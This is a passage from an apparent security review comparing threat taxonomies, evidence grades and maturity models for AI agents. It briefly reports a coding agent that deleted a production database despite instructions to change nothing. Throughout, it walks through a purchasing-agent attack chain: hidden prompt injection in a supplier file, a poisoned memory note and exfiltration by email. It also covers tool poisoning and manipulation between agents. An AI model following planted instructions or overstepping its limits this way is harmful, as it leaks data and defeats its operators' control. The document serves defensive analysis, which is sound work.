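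Much of this growth concerns agents. MITRE added the first large set of agent techniques in autumn 2025, working with the security company Zenity, and a second round in early 2026 for agents that operate web browsers. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Siemens, helped produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month and has added a filter by evidence grade.

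Poisoned tools are a good example of how finely ATLAS divides things. OWASP has one entry for them, ASI04, while MITRE has at least four, which follow the attacker's progress:

- MITRE's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers an attacker who puts a malicious tool on a public site, such as GitHub or a package registry.
- MITRE's *AI Agent Tool* covers the use of tools to compromise a victim's supply chain. It cites a poisoned MCP server that attackers used to steal private user data.
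- MITRE's *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* covers the point at which a victim's agent calls the tool.
- MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers an attacker who alters a harmless tool that the agent already uses, for example by changing its description, and keeps influence over the agent that way.

The division matters in practice because a company that vets tools only at installation has some protection against a new malicious tool but none against a trusted tool that changes later.

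Because the entries are this small, analysts can also compare incidents step by step. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE did this for incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that carries out tasks without continuous human oversight. MITRE matched the events in each incident to ATLAS techniques, diagrammed their order and looked for "chokepoints", techniques that attackers rely on. A defence at a chokepoint can stop many attacks that otherwise differ.

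In MITRE's ATLAS, the purchasing attack maps to a chain of techniques. The tampered delivery schedule matches AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, which covers malicious content placed where one of the agent's tools will retrieve it. The hidden text in the file is also an LLM Prompt Injection. The false note falls under AI Agent Context Poisoning, which has a sub-technique for memory. The final email is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation. Zenity, which helped write that entry, describes the technique as sending stolen data out through a seemingly legitimate action, such as an email.

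MITRE's *AI Agent Tools* entry, which covers collecting data through an agent, does not quite fit this chain. It describes an adversary who prompts the agent to call its tools, but in the purchasing case an employee did that, with an ordinary request for contract renewals. The attacker's note only changed where the results went. A detection rule for unusual contract look-ups would therefore not flag this attack.

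The chain gives the company several places to look for traces, in the order they would appear. It leaves out the company's failure to require approval for outgoing email, because ATLAS entries describe only what adversaries do. ATLAS also has no field for the three weeks between the note and the leak, which LASM's time axis would capture. The link from these attacks to concrete defences is still incomplete. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defensive techniques, has pages for agent techniques such as AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, but contributors have not yet connected these techniques to the digital objects that a defence would inspect.

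### The guidance from six government agencies

On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US agency for cybersecurity, announced joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The original, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), has five categories of risk:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when someone steals or imitates its identity.
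- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices at set-up, such as checking permissions once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that act in unexpected ways, with or without an attacker. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.
- Structural risks come from the connections among agents, tools and the outside world, through which one error can spread.
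- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which component or decision caused an action.

Before these five categories, the agencies discuss broader issues, including weaknesses inherited from language models, a larger attack surface and greater complexity, but they don't count any of these as a sixth category.

These categories serve as headings for discussion between managers and engineers, and they would fail most of Howard and Longstaff's tests. In the agencies' example of a design risk, a customer support agent includes a third-party component with overly broad access, relies on old permission checks and runs in a poorly separated environment. This example could equally illustrate privilege risk or structural risk. The agencies seem to accept this overlap, since they note that design choices compound privilege risks. They refer readers to OWASP and ATLAS for detailed threat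 modelling.

One of their scenarios resembles the purchasing case. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action carries a trusted identity. The company in the purchasing case did better by not letting its agent approve payments, but it made the same mistake with email.

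The guidance therefore places the purchasing attack primarily under privilege, and it is the only one of the lists that leads directly to the question of why the agent could email contracts to a stranger. The attack also fits under behaviour risk, which includes prompt injection and agents that leak data while appearing to work normally. The agencies mention memory as part of the attack surface, but none of their five categories is dedicated to it, so a manager who worked through them all might never ask who can write to the agent's notes.

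### Cisco's framework

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) covers both attacks on AI systems and harmful content that such systems may produce in a single taxonomy of 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It doesn't list procedures, because there are too many and they change too fast. Two further lists, linked to the main taxonomy, cover 14 types of threat to MCP and 22 to the supply chain of AI models.

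An entry's number shows its place in the taxonomy. AITech-5.1 is the first technique under objective 5, Persistence, and AISubtech-5.1.1 is a variant of it in which an attacker injects content into long-term or short-term memory. For some subtechniques, Chang and colleagues provide a definition, a list of methods and a scenario. In the scenario for "trusted agent spoofing", an attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate database tool but with higher priority, so agents call the attacker's version.

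Chang and colleagues assign each technique a single main objective, although they acknowledge that many serve several. For example, they file detection evasion under supply-chain compromise but note that it helps with nearly every other objective. Truong-Le and colleagues take a similar approach to techniques that serve several objectives.

The objectives are of different kinds. Persistence and model theft are things an attacker might want, jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) is a method, and "multi-modal risks" refers to a type of input. Of the 112 subtechniques, 25 are categories of harmful content, from profanity to unauthorised medical advice. These categories are useful for filtering a chatbot's answers, but they make the taxonomy look more detailed about attacks than it is.

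The report's main text and appendix use different labels for some entries, which can mislead anyone who cites it. AITech-1.3 is "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the text and "Goal Manipulation" in the appendix. Objective 2 is data theft in the text and jailbreaking in the appendix. The appendix has the complete list, but it mistakenly gives one entry, Model Inversion, a technique's prefix and a subtechnique's number. Cisco also keeps a current list on its website and planned to add a separate taxonomy for agents, so readers may interpret a number cited without a date differently.

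Chang and colleagues compare their framework with ATLAS, OWASP and others on seven points, such as content safety and supply chain, and give their own a "yes" on all seven. Some of their criticism is fair. They find that OWASP's Top 10 gives too little detail about how attacks appear in practice, and they point out that ATLAS does not prescribe controls or governance. But their table, from December 2025, gives ATLAS a "no" on multi-agent systems and tools. "Partial" would have been more accurate, because MITRE had by then published entries on collecting data through an agent's tools and on smuggling it out through them.

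Cisco's taxonomy describes the purchasing attack more precisely than the others, as indirect prompt injection (AITech-1.2) followed by memory injection (AISubtech-5.1.1) and data exfiltration via agent tooling (AISubtech-8.2.3). But the note could also be classified as Memory System Corruption (AITech-7.2), which falls under the objective of sabotage. To choose between the two memory techniques, an analyst has to decide whether the attacker wanted a lasting foothold or wanted to damage the agent's reliability. The leak suggests a foothold, but if the company had found the note before any data leaked, its analysts would have had to guess.

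### MAESTRO

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published MAESTRO, a threat modelling method for systems with AI agents, in 2025. Its seven layers are foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where agents interact with users and each other. An analyst assigns the parts of a system to these layers, lists the threats to each layer, and then looks for attacks that cross layers.

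MAESTRO and Chu's LASM both have seven layers but divide the system differently. LASM has separate layers for an agent's reasoning, memory and tool execution, while MAESTRO covers more of the agent's surroundings, with one layer for servers and networks and another for monitoring. A finding labelled "layer 3" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the taxonomy, because layer 3 is memory in LASM and the agent framework in MAESTRO.

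The purchasing attack crosses several MAESTRO layers. The stored note belongs to data operations, the code that loads it into the model's context to the agent framework, and the supplier's email to the ecosystem. The failure to notice the email to the false auditor belongs to evaluation and observability. This mapping shows the company which teams to invite to the review, since different people probably run the memory store, the agent software and the monitoring. The company learns little about the attack itself, because a completely different one, such as a dishonest employee corrupting the supplier database, could touch the same layers.

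### Where the lists correspond and where they don't

The table shows the closest entries for six problems. The matches rest on the definitions, and none of them is exact.

| Problem | OWASP Top 10 | MITRE ATLAS | Cisco | Six-agency guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a document | ASI01 | LLM Prompt Injection | Indirect Prompt Injection | Behaviour |
| A malicious or altered tool | ASI04 | Four or more entries, by stage | Tool Exploitation; Dependency / Plugin Compromise | Structural |
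| False content in memory | ASI06 | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Memory System Persistence; Memory System Corruption | No heading of its own |
| Data sent out through the agent's tools | An outcome of ASI01 or ASI02 | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Data Exfiltration via Agent Tooling | Behaviour; accountability |
| Exhausted computing resources | No entry of its own | Denial of AI Service | Disruption of Availability | Structural |
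| Harmful action with no attacker | ASI10, in part | Outside its scope | Harmful content only | Behaviour |

The taxonomies all include prompt injection, but they differ on the later stages of an attack. MITRE and Cisco list data theft as a separate entry, whereas OWASP mentions it as an impact of other risks. A company that converted its incident records from MITRE's ATLAS to OWASP's Top 10 would lose the record of the theft. Converting back wouldn't recover it, because OWASP's ASI01 category covers both attacks that steal data and attacks that do something else.

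Accidents are the other main gap. The Replit agent that deleted a database fits ASI10 and the agencies' behaviour category, but it doesn't fit ATLAS, which by design covers only what adversaries do. A company using ATLAS alone would need another way to record damage its agents cause without an attacker's involvement.

OWASP also has an entry, ASI09, for the risk that a person is misled into approving a harmful action. None of Cisco's 40 techniques is specifically about this risk. The purchasing company relies on a finance employee to catch bad payments, so ASI09 could be the most important entry for its next incident.

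A team can record incidents using the most detailed list it can manage and derive the broader labels from those records. For example, it can summarise an incident recorded as a chain of ATLAS techniques under one or two OWASP entries in a report to management. It can't reconstruct the chain from the OWASP entries, because "ASI06" alone doesn't show how the false content got into memory or what the agent did with it.

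### A comparison of 16 frameworks

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to NIST's request for information on agent security, tries to measure how much each framework covers. It considers only systems in which several agents work together.

They first compiled an 86-chapter technical description of such systems. They then prompted a generative AI model to find threats to each component and explain why each threat differed from those already known for single, stateless AI systems. This produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them for plausibility, and the researchers organised the risks into 193 main items in nine categories, including memory poisoning, data leakage and identity. Finally, they scored 16 frameworks against every item on a three-point scale.

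Of the 16 frameworks, OWASP's agentic security work had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%, and was also the strongest for the design phase. A generative AI toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office was the strongest for development and operation. The frameworks were weakest on non-determinism (an agent may act differently on identical input), with a mean score of 1.231, and data leakage, with 1.340. Five threats got no coverage from any framework.

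The 65.3% may overstate OWASP's coverage. Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers a majority of any single category, which seems impossible if OWASP covers almost two thirds of the whole. The figures can be reconciled if the scores run from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. OWASP's average would then be about 1.96, just under the 2 that the researchers set as the minimum they expected. A framework that addressed nothing would still get 33%, and OWASP would be about 48% of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top. It would still be the best of the 16 frameworks.

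The list of threats is a weaker foundation than its size implies. Some items are hard to tell apart. One describes tools that run invisibly behind inline suggestions, chat windows and other interfaces, and another describes the same problem for inline suggestions alone, so a framework that neglects this issue loses points twice. Several others concern the design of approval screens, such as a button labelled "Update customer record" that conceals direct changes to a production database. These are real problems, but a framework can describe attacks well without covering interface design. Truong-Le and colleagues started from attacks in published sources, which limits them to what people have already written about. Starting from a model's suggestions avoids that limit but includes threats that nobody has encountered.

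Much of the comparison is irrelevant to the purchasing company, which runs one agent. The comparison does support using OWASP's material as a starting point for design, and it gives the company a reason to look elsewhere for help with data leakage, which is how its incident ended. Nguyen and colleagues measured whether a framework addresses a threat but did not test the defences, so the scores are not evidence of whether OWASP's advice on memory would have stopped the false note.

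## How well each attack technique is evidenced

An attack taxonomy can list techniques that thieves have used alongside ones that have only worked in a laboratory. An evidence grade records whether researchers have shown a technique, someone has demonstrated it on a real system, or attackers have used it.

### The three grades in ATLAS

MITRE added evidence grades to ATLAS in September 2025, under the name "technique maturity". There are three:

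- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise, where testers play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries, lists the supply-chain technique AI Agent Tool as "realized", citing a backdoor in postmark-mcp, a package that connects agents to an email service. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the attackers published fifteen clean versions before adding one line of code that stole data. PromptRiskDB lists *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, in which an attacker with access to an agent makes it call its tools, as "demonstrated".

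The AiTM attack fits the definition of "feasible", though MITRE might grade it differently. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attack's inventors intercepted messages between three agents and made the agents change their answers to a multiple-choice test. MITRE's release note doesn't give totals for each grade, but the ATLAS data file has a field for the grade, so a team can count the techniques at each grade in the release it uses.

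The grade does not measure how often a technique is used or how much damage it can do. A single incident is enough for "realized", and a technique that has worked only in a laboratory could do far more damage than one that criminals use every day. Although MITRE calls the grade "maturity", it applies to the technique, so it is the same for every organisation, whatever the quality of its security.

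MITRE CTID (2026), the MITRE centre that worked on the ATLAS website, says the site's filter by grade helps users prioritise between emerging and mature threats. Filtering this way is reasonable for a first pass, but a team that hides everything below "realized" will miss the techniques that attackers adopt next. The grade also reflects past use, so a technique would keep it even after vendors fixed the flaw behind it.

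MITRE grades individual techniques, but the purchasing-agent attack is a chain of them. The attack on Gemini's memory worked on a real product, so memory poisoning has at least been demonstrated. Sending data out through an agent's tools may be equally well evidenced. Evidence for each technique doesn't mean that anyone has shown the whole chain working with three weeks between the note and the leak.

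### How OWASP combined votes with incident records

A company can't tell from a grade which of two realized techniques attackers use more. OWASP moved towards using numbers in its 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications, published in August (OWASP, 2026), after relying on expert judgement alone in earlier editions. The list covers applications that include a language model and is separate from the Top 10 for agents.

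ReversingLabs, a security vendor, describes the new method with comments from Steve Wilson, who founded the list. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, found enough detail in 6,639 of them, and the other 1,075 (about 14%) were excluded. A vote by hundreds of practitioners determined three quarters of the ranking, and the records determined one quarter. The project leaders kept the records' share low so that one noisy year of data could not override the practitioners. They consider a quarter enough to move an entry by a tier when the records and the vote differ widely.

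OWASP calls the 6,639 records real-world incidents, but not all of them are attacks. Vulnerability databases list product flaws, which researchers often find before anyone exploits them. Harm databases can include cases with no attacker, such as someone relying on a wrong answer. The public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* counts reproducible research demonstrations and red-team findings as incidents, alongside real breaches. It also has one entry for each test in garak, NVIDIA's scanner for weaknesses in language models.

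#### Why Excessive Agency rose

Excessive Agency climbed from sixth place to third. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes it as a weakness that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. Its causes are excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. The purchasing agent's freedom to email anyone is an example.

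In a September press release from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, says expert judgement and the record agree most clearly on this risk. If so, the records confirmed its rise more than they caused it, because they carry only a quarter of the weight and change little when they agree with the expert judgement that carries the rest. The likelier cause is a change in what companies run. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but that agents with memory, tools and file permissions had become normal by 2026.

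Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, is sceptical of the ranking. He argues that a system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own security gaps. This is an objection to the usual remedy and does not establish how often excessive agency does harm.

#### Where the vote and the records disagreed

Prompt injection kept first place in OWASP's list, although it would have missed the top ten on incident records alone. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP attributes the low incident ranking to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard to stop injection that few clean exploits reach a public database.

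This may be true, but the low count can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if database staff filed injections under the harm they caused, if victims never noticed them, or if attackers seldom used them. A high count would have supported ranking prompt injection first, and OWASP treats a low count as compatible with that ranking too, so the ranking depends on the vote.

Misinformation had the widest gap in the other direction. Voters ranked it near the bottom, although it was near the top in the records. It moved from ninth place to seventh, which Invicti considers too small a change because a wrong answer can now trigger a tool call instead of just misleading a reader.

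The published weights are not enough to reproduce the ranking. If OWASP had averaged plain ranks, with lower scores being better, prompt injection would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, because it came first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the records. Sensitive Information Disclosure, on which Invicti reports full agreement, would score about 2 and take first place. It came second in the actual ranking, so OWASP must have combined something other than plain ranks, such as vote totals.

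### Incidents behind the agent list

OWASP published *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* in June. According to Help Net Security, the previous year's edition catalogued plausible threats. The new one cites vendor advisories, breach reports or CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of software flaws) for nearly all ten categories in OWASP's agent list, which OWASP labels ASI.

That is a real advance, but these documents are evidence of different things, as four of the cases show.

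| Case | What happened | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Attackers added data-stealing code to a trusted tool | Use by real attackers |
| LiteLLM | An autonomous attack bot published two backdoored versions of a package that dozens of agent frameworks rely on | Use by real attackers |
| Cursor, CVE-2026-22708 | A flaw let an attacker turn pre-approved commands in a coding agent into a way of running malicious code | A weakness in a real product |
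| Replit | A coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing | Real harm without an attacker |

Under MITRE's definitions, the first two cases would justify the grade "realized". The Cursor entry alone would not, because a CVE can record a flaw that nobody has exploited. Even for LiteLLM, the extent of the harm is uncertain. The packages had nearly 47,000 downloads in the three hours before the backdoor disappeared, but one company's automated systems can download a package many times.

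OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten ASI categories, and Help Net Security describes it as the technique that links most of the incidents. But injection rarely appears in the records for the Top 10 for LLM Applications. The two results are compatible if analysts count injection as a cause in one project and classify cases by outcome in the other. A leak that began with hidden text in a document could then be recorded as an injection in the first project and a disclosure in the second.

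### "Connecting the Dots": what researchers have tested

Incident records cover what people noticed in live systems. Experiments are the other main source of evidence, and Baek and colleagues reviewed them in September. They first drew 32 families of threat from 66 studies published between 2022 and 2026. They describe each family along four linked dimensions, written T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩:

- S is the set of affected surfaces, such as the agent's goals, reasoning, memory or tools, or the supply chain.
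- B is the set of boundaries where hostile information or authority enters or spreads, for example between an agent and a tool or between two agents.
- P is the set of security properties that the attack violates, such as confidentiality or the integrity of the agent's goal.
- A is the set of architectures in which researchers have tested the threat, from a single agent to several kinds of multi-agent system.

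The fourth dimension records evidence about the attack rather than a feature of it. A missing label means that the reviewed studies report no test in that architecture, so the architecture may still be vulnerable.

Each dimension can hold several labels. The purchasing attack affects reasoning, memory and tools, enters from the agent's environment, and violates confidentiality and the integrity of stored knowledge. An analyst doesn't have to choose a decisive cause, as they would under Truong-Le and colleagues' rules. However, the labels have no order, so the description would be the same whether the leak came three seconds or three weeks after the note.

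AiTM and another study, MAMA, both examine attacks that cross the boundary between agents, but their results look contradictory. Agents connected in a chain were particularly vulnerable in AiTM, while in MAMA the chain was among the arrangements that leaked less. Considering the boundary together with the property under attack helps explain the difference, because AiTM's attackers change what the agents do, whereas MAMA's attacking agent extracts invented personal data from another agent. The safest arrangement therefore depends on which property needs protection, which a designer who looked only at the boundary might miss.

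#### How the survey judges the tests

Baek and colleagues then examined 22 studies that carried out attacks and released at least one public artifact, such as code, attack prompts or test data. They also examined 11 security benchmarks (standard sets of tests). Ten of the benchmarks come from those 22 studies, so the two groups largely share the same evidence.

The survey calls the quality of such tests "evaluation maturity", a third use of "maturity" alongside MITRE's grade and an organisation's level. It considers which systems the researchers attacked, how realistic the setting was, how the researchers defined success, whether they tested defences, and how much another team would need to repeat the work. It gives no overall score. The first of its 13 open questions is how to assess all this consistently across different threats.

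The definition of success matters most when reading a published figure. Baek and colleagues separate three levels, which the purchasing case can illustrate:

1. Model compromise: the hidden text changes the model's response, for example by making it repeat the claim about the auditor.
2. Agent compromise: the agent changes its state, plan or action, for example by saving the false note.
3. System impact: a harmful change occurs that someone can verify, such as contract records leaving the company.

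Researchers use "attack success rate" for all three. AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security cases, checks whether the attacker achieved their objective in a simulated email, banking or travel environment. The AiTM experiment on test questions checks whether the agents' answers changed as the attacker specified. The two rates are therefore not comparable.

Defences have received less attention than attacks. Only seven of the 22 studies tested a defence, and the seven include tests in which the attacker did not adapt. A result against a fixed set of attack prompts is little evidence of how a defence would perform against an attacker who can see that the first attempt failed and try again.

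#### Threats with names but few tests

The 22 studies concentrate on prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Sixteen of them test single agents, as do ten of the 11 benchmarks. The survey has much less to report on several threats that appear in its own taxonomy:

- compromise that persists from one session to the next
- manipulation of the people who approve an agent's actions
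- failures of governance and oversight
- attacks on the supply chain and on the infrastructure that agents share
- collusion among agents, or agents that deceive some of their partners and not others

Some parts of the purchasing attack have been tested more than others. Researchers have tested memory poisoning fairly often, but few of the 22 studies examine whether the poisoned memory affects a later session. AgentLAB, a benchmark with 644 attack cases, comes closest because it plants the malicious memory first and exploits it in a separate scenario. The company's main safeguard, having a finance employee approve payments, falls in one of the thinly tested areas.

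Baek and colleagues stress that these gaps describe their selection, not the whole field. Requiring public artifacts may contribute to the gaps, since researchers have good reason to withhold working attacks on commercial products. Chu's count of papers also included relatively few slow attacks, which makes that gap more believable, but the two surveys draw on much of the same literature.

### From "many reports" to "likely here"

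A security team that sees many reports of a technique will naturally conclude that it is likely to meet that technique. The inference needs more premises than it appears to:

1. The reports describe separate attacks, and not flaws, demonstrations or the same event several times.
2. People report attacks of different kinds at roughly the same rate.
3. The organisations in the reports resemble this one in their agents, exposure and attackers.
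4. Attackers will continue to do what they did in the period covered.

The first premise doesn't hold for much of the available data, as the contents of vulnerability databases show. Better records can partly fix this. Users of *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* can filter its 7,725 entries by whether they are curated, reviewed or automatic, which helps them remove bad entries. But filtering can't add attacks that nobody reported.

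Reporting bias undermines the second premise, because the number of reports depends on how often victims report a technique as well as how often attackers use it. Suppose attackers use one technique 100 times and victims report half of those attacks, while attackers use another technique 1,000 times and victims report 2%. The public record would then contain 50 reports of the first and 20 of the second, although the second is ten times as common. Nobody knows the reporting rates for attacks on agents.

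Vulnerability databases may miss some attacks on AI agents because they were designed for flaws in code, and a model that follows an instruction in a document may have no faulty line of code to report. Sarker and Imran (2026) considered it unclear whether traditional disclosure captures such risks, so they collected 295 GitHub security advisories involving language models.

Advisory counts have the same weakness. Help Net Security lists 57 for the workflow platform n8n, 22 for Claude Code and 15 for AutoGPT. n8n may have more because it has more flaws, more users, more researchers examining it, or maintainers who disclose more of what they find. To estimate likelihood from any of these counts, a team would also need to know how many installations were exposed and for how long.

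Researchers' choice of targets creates a related bias. It is easier to test one agent in one session than several agents over a month, and easier to inspect open-source software than a company's private purchasing system. Baek and colleagues' selection concentrates on single agents, as we would expect if researchers preferred convenient targets, whether or not attackers share that preference. There are more papers on prompt injection than on collusion, but a defender can infer little from that about which one criminals use more.

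Attacks that leave no trace are harder still to correct for, and low counts are least reliable for them. Each step of the purchasing attack looked like the agent's daily work, so the company would have reported zero attacks if nobody had discovered the leak. Baek and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which an attacker spreads malicious behaviour over time or across several agents so that each event stays below the detection threshold.

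Whether the third premise holds depends on the company. MITRE investigated OpenClaw and inferred the "likeliest" techniques, to use the word in Sundar's title, from incidents involving that one agent. The result is useful to a company that runs OpenClaw or something similar, but it is weaker evidence for the purchasing company, whose agent has different tools and receives its hostile text from suppliers. The fourth premise is also fragile for now, because companies are changing what their agents can do from year to year.

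Defenders of incident data can accept most of this and still reply that the alternative, opinion, has its own biases. Practitioners hear about the same publicised attacks, and they may vote for the risks they already work on. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data shows what has caused harm. Misinformation best supports this reply, because without the incident records OWASP would have had no reason to question the voters' low ranking of it.

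I find the reply convincing as a case for collecting the data, and OWASP's cautious weighting fits the quality of what it had.

A confirmed attack shows that a technique works outside the laboratory, which can justify giving it a higher priority. But a lack of reports is a poor reason to lower a technique's priority, especially when the attack would look like ordinary work in the logs.

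## What a security maturity level measures

After the leak, the purchasing company also wanted to know what it should have had in place. Many organisations use their level on a maturity model to help answer that question. If the company checks its agent's memory only when someone remembers to, its level for that practice is low. The level rises when the company has a written procedure, someone responsible for it, and records showing that people follow it. It rises again when the company measures the results and adjusts the procedure.

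### What a level is not

A maturity level describes how well an organisation runs its security controls, whereas a checklist shows which controls are present. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) describes maturity and leaves the full list of controls to a separate catalogue. For example, one sign of its second level is that staff reconcile three sources of information by hand. This suggests that a programme has moved beyond improvising, but it isn't a control to aim for. The Alliance chose such indicators because they distinguish one level from the next, so a company that meets one is probably near that level but may not have reached it.

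A maturity level is a position on a scale, and organisations often assign it to themselves. It differs from a certificate, which records a pass-or-fail judgement, usually by an outside body, that something met fixed requirements on a certain date. Organisations can get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

A risk rating depends on the deployment. Suppose another company, whose agent only books meeting rooms, follows the same security procedures as the purchasing company. Both companies would be at the same maturity level, but an attacker who hijacked the purchasing agent could do much more damage.

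A maturity level also does not show whether attacks succeed. The purchasing company could document its agent's permissions, train its staff and test the agent every month, and the agent might still follow most of the hidden instructions it reads. The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges that its model does not show whether a particular AI project is secure.

Some maturity scales also measure how far an organisation has gone in adopting agents. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) places shared access controls and logging at Level 2. At Level 4, a central program sets priorities and coordinates agents across workflows. A hospital that climbs this scale gets better governance but also more autonomous agents, so its risk could rise with its level. OWASP's Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) covered in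 June, grades adoption and governance separately.

### One level or a level for each practice

In a staged model, each level requires a fixed set of practices, and an organisation that lacks any of them stays below that level. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) gives Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), a long-established model for organisational processes, as an example. Other models grade each practice separately and produce a profile.

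Suppose the purchasing company is at level 4 for approving payments but at level 1 for controlling outgoing email and for checking memory. A staged model that requires all three practices would put the company at level 1. The average is 2, which is not its level for any of them. The profile, which lists the three levels separately, is the most useful for deciding what to fix, although it is harder to present to a board than a single number.

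Models also differ in where their criteria come from. OWASP's Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) is prescriptive: its developers decide what an organisation should do at each of three levels per practice. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is descriptive, and its assessors interview firms and record which security activities they observe. SAMM therefore suits a company that wants a plan, while BSIMM suits a company that wants to compare itself with its peers. Neither expert recommendation nor popularity proves that an activity stops attacks. Popularity is an especially weak guide to securing AI agents, because most firms have little experience of running them.

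SAMM covers software development in general. OWASP SAMM's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2026) acknowledges that SAMM does not explicitly mention AI. The project team thinks that practices such as threat modelling and incident response still apply, but refers readers to more specific frameworks for the controls. The team also warns of "maturity inflation". If developers start producing ten times as much software with AI, a maturity level assessed before the change may no longer describe the organisation, even if it still follows all the same practices.

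### CISA's zero trust model and NIST's tiers

Zero trust is a security strategy in which an organisation trusts no user or device merely for being inside its network and checks each request for access. CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023) grades progress towards it in five pillars: identity, devices, networks, applications and workloads, and data. Three capabilities apply across all five: visibility and analytics, automation and orchestration, and governance. An organisation can advance in each pillar at a different pace until further progress requires coordination between pillars, so an assessment naturally produces a profile with a level for each pillar.

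The four levels run from manual, isolated measures to automated and connected ones. The table shows this for two of the criteria.

| Level | Access rights | What the organisation can see |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Staff limit access to what is necessary only when they first grant it | Logs that staff connect with one another only to a limited extent |
| Initial | Some rights change afterwards in response to events | A combined view of internal systems |
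| Advanced | Rights change with assessments of risk | A central view, which is starting to include systems hosted elsewhere |
| Optimal | Systems automatically grant just enough access, when someone needs it | A central view with continuous monitoring |

If the purchasing company set its agent's access once and never reviewed it, it would be at the Traditional level for access rights. A higher level would help, but might not have prevented the leak. The employee had asked for contract renewals, so even a system that granted access task by task would have let the agent read contracts and send mail. The company needed to limit who the agent could send contracts to. CISA wrote the model for enterprise systems. AI-ZTMM later adapted it for organisations that run agents and kept its four levels.

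NIST's *CSF Tier* entry lists four tiers in the Cybersecurity Framework: Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive. They describe how rigorously an organisation governs and manages cybersecurity risk. Although they resemble maturity levels, NIST stated in the 2018 version of the framework that tiers "do not represent maturity levels" and are meant to support decisions about managing risk and allocating resources. It encouraged organisations to move to a higher tier when a cost-benefit analysis favoured it.

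Under NIST (2024) guidance for the current version, an organisation's leaders select the tier it should meet, considering its threats, legal duties, objectives and resources. They can use NIST's tier descriptions, change them or write their own, so two companies that both report Tier 3 may have used different definitions. In practice the tiers are more like a maturity model than the 2018 wording suggests, since they run from informal responses to continuous improvement and organisations use them to track progress. The main difference is that NIST offers the tiers to help organisations choose a target and does not supply a common test that would make the results comparable.

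### Models made for AI

OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA), from August 2025, adapts SAMM to AI. Tripwire, a security vendor, lists AIMA's eight domains as responsible AI, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. Each domain has three levels. An organisation can fill in a short questionnaire or go through a detailed audit of evidence, so a published AIMA level means little unless the organisation states which method it used. AIMA also covers more than security, so a company could raise its responsible AI level by improving fairness and transparency without making its agents any harder to attack.

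The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published its model in May 2026. *AI Security Maturity Model eBook* (Cochran, 2026) describes five stages, from Unaware/Ad Hoc to Optimizing/Adaptive, and three pillars. Protect covers securing AI systems, Utilize covers using AI for security work, and Govern covers policy and oversight. Assessors score each question from 0 to 5, and a capability without documentary evidence gets at most 2, however good it is.

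The table compares these with the Cloud Security Alliance's model and with AgentStripes, which grades software rather than organisations.

| Model | What it grades | Scale | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP AIMA | An organisation's AI practices | Eight domains, three levels each | Questionnaire or detailed audit |
| SANS | An organisation's AI security, including its use of AI for defence | Three pillars, five stages | Documents for any score above 2 |
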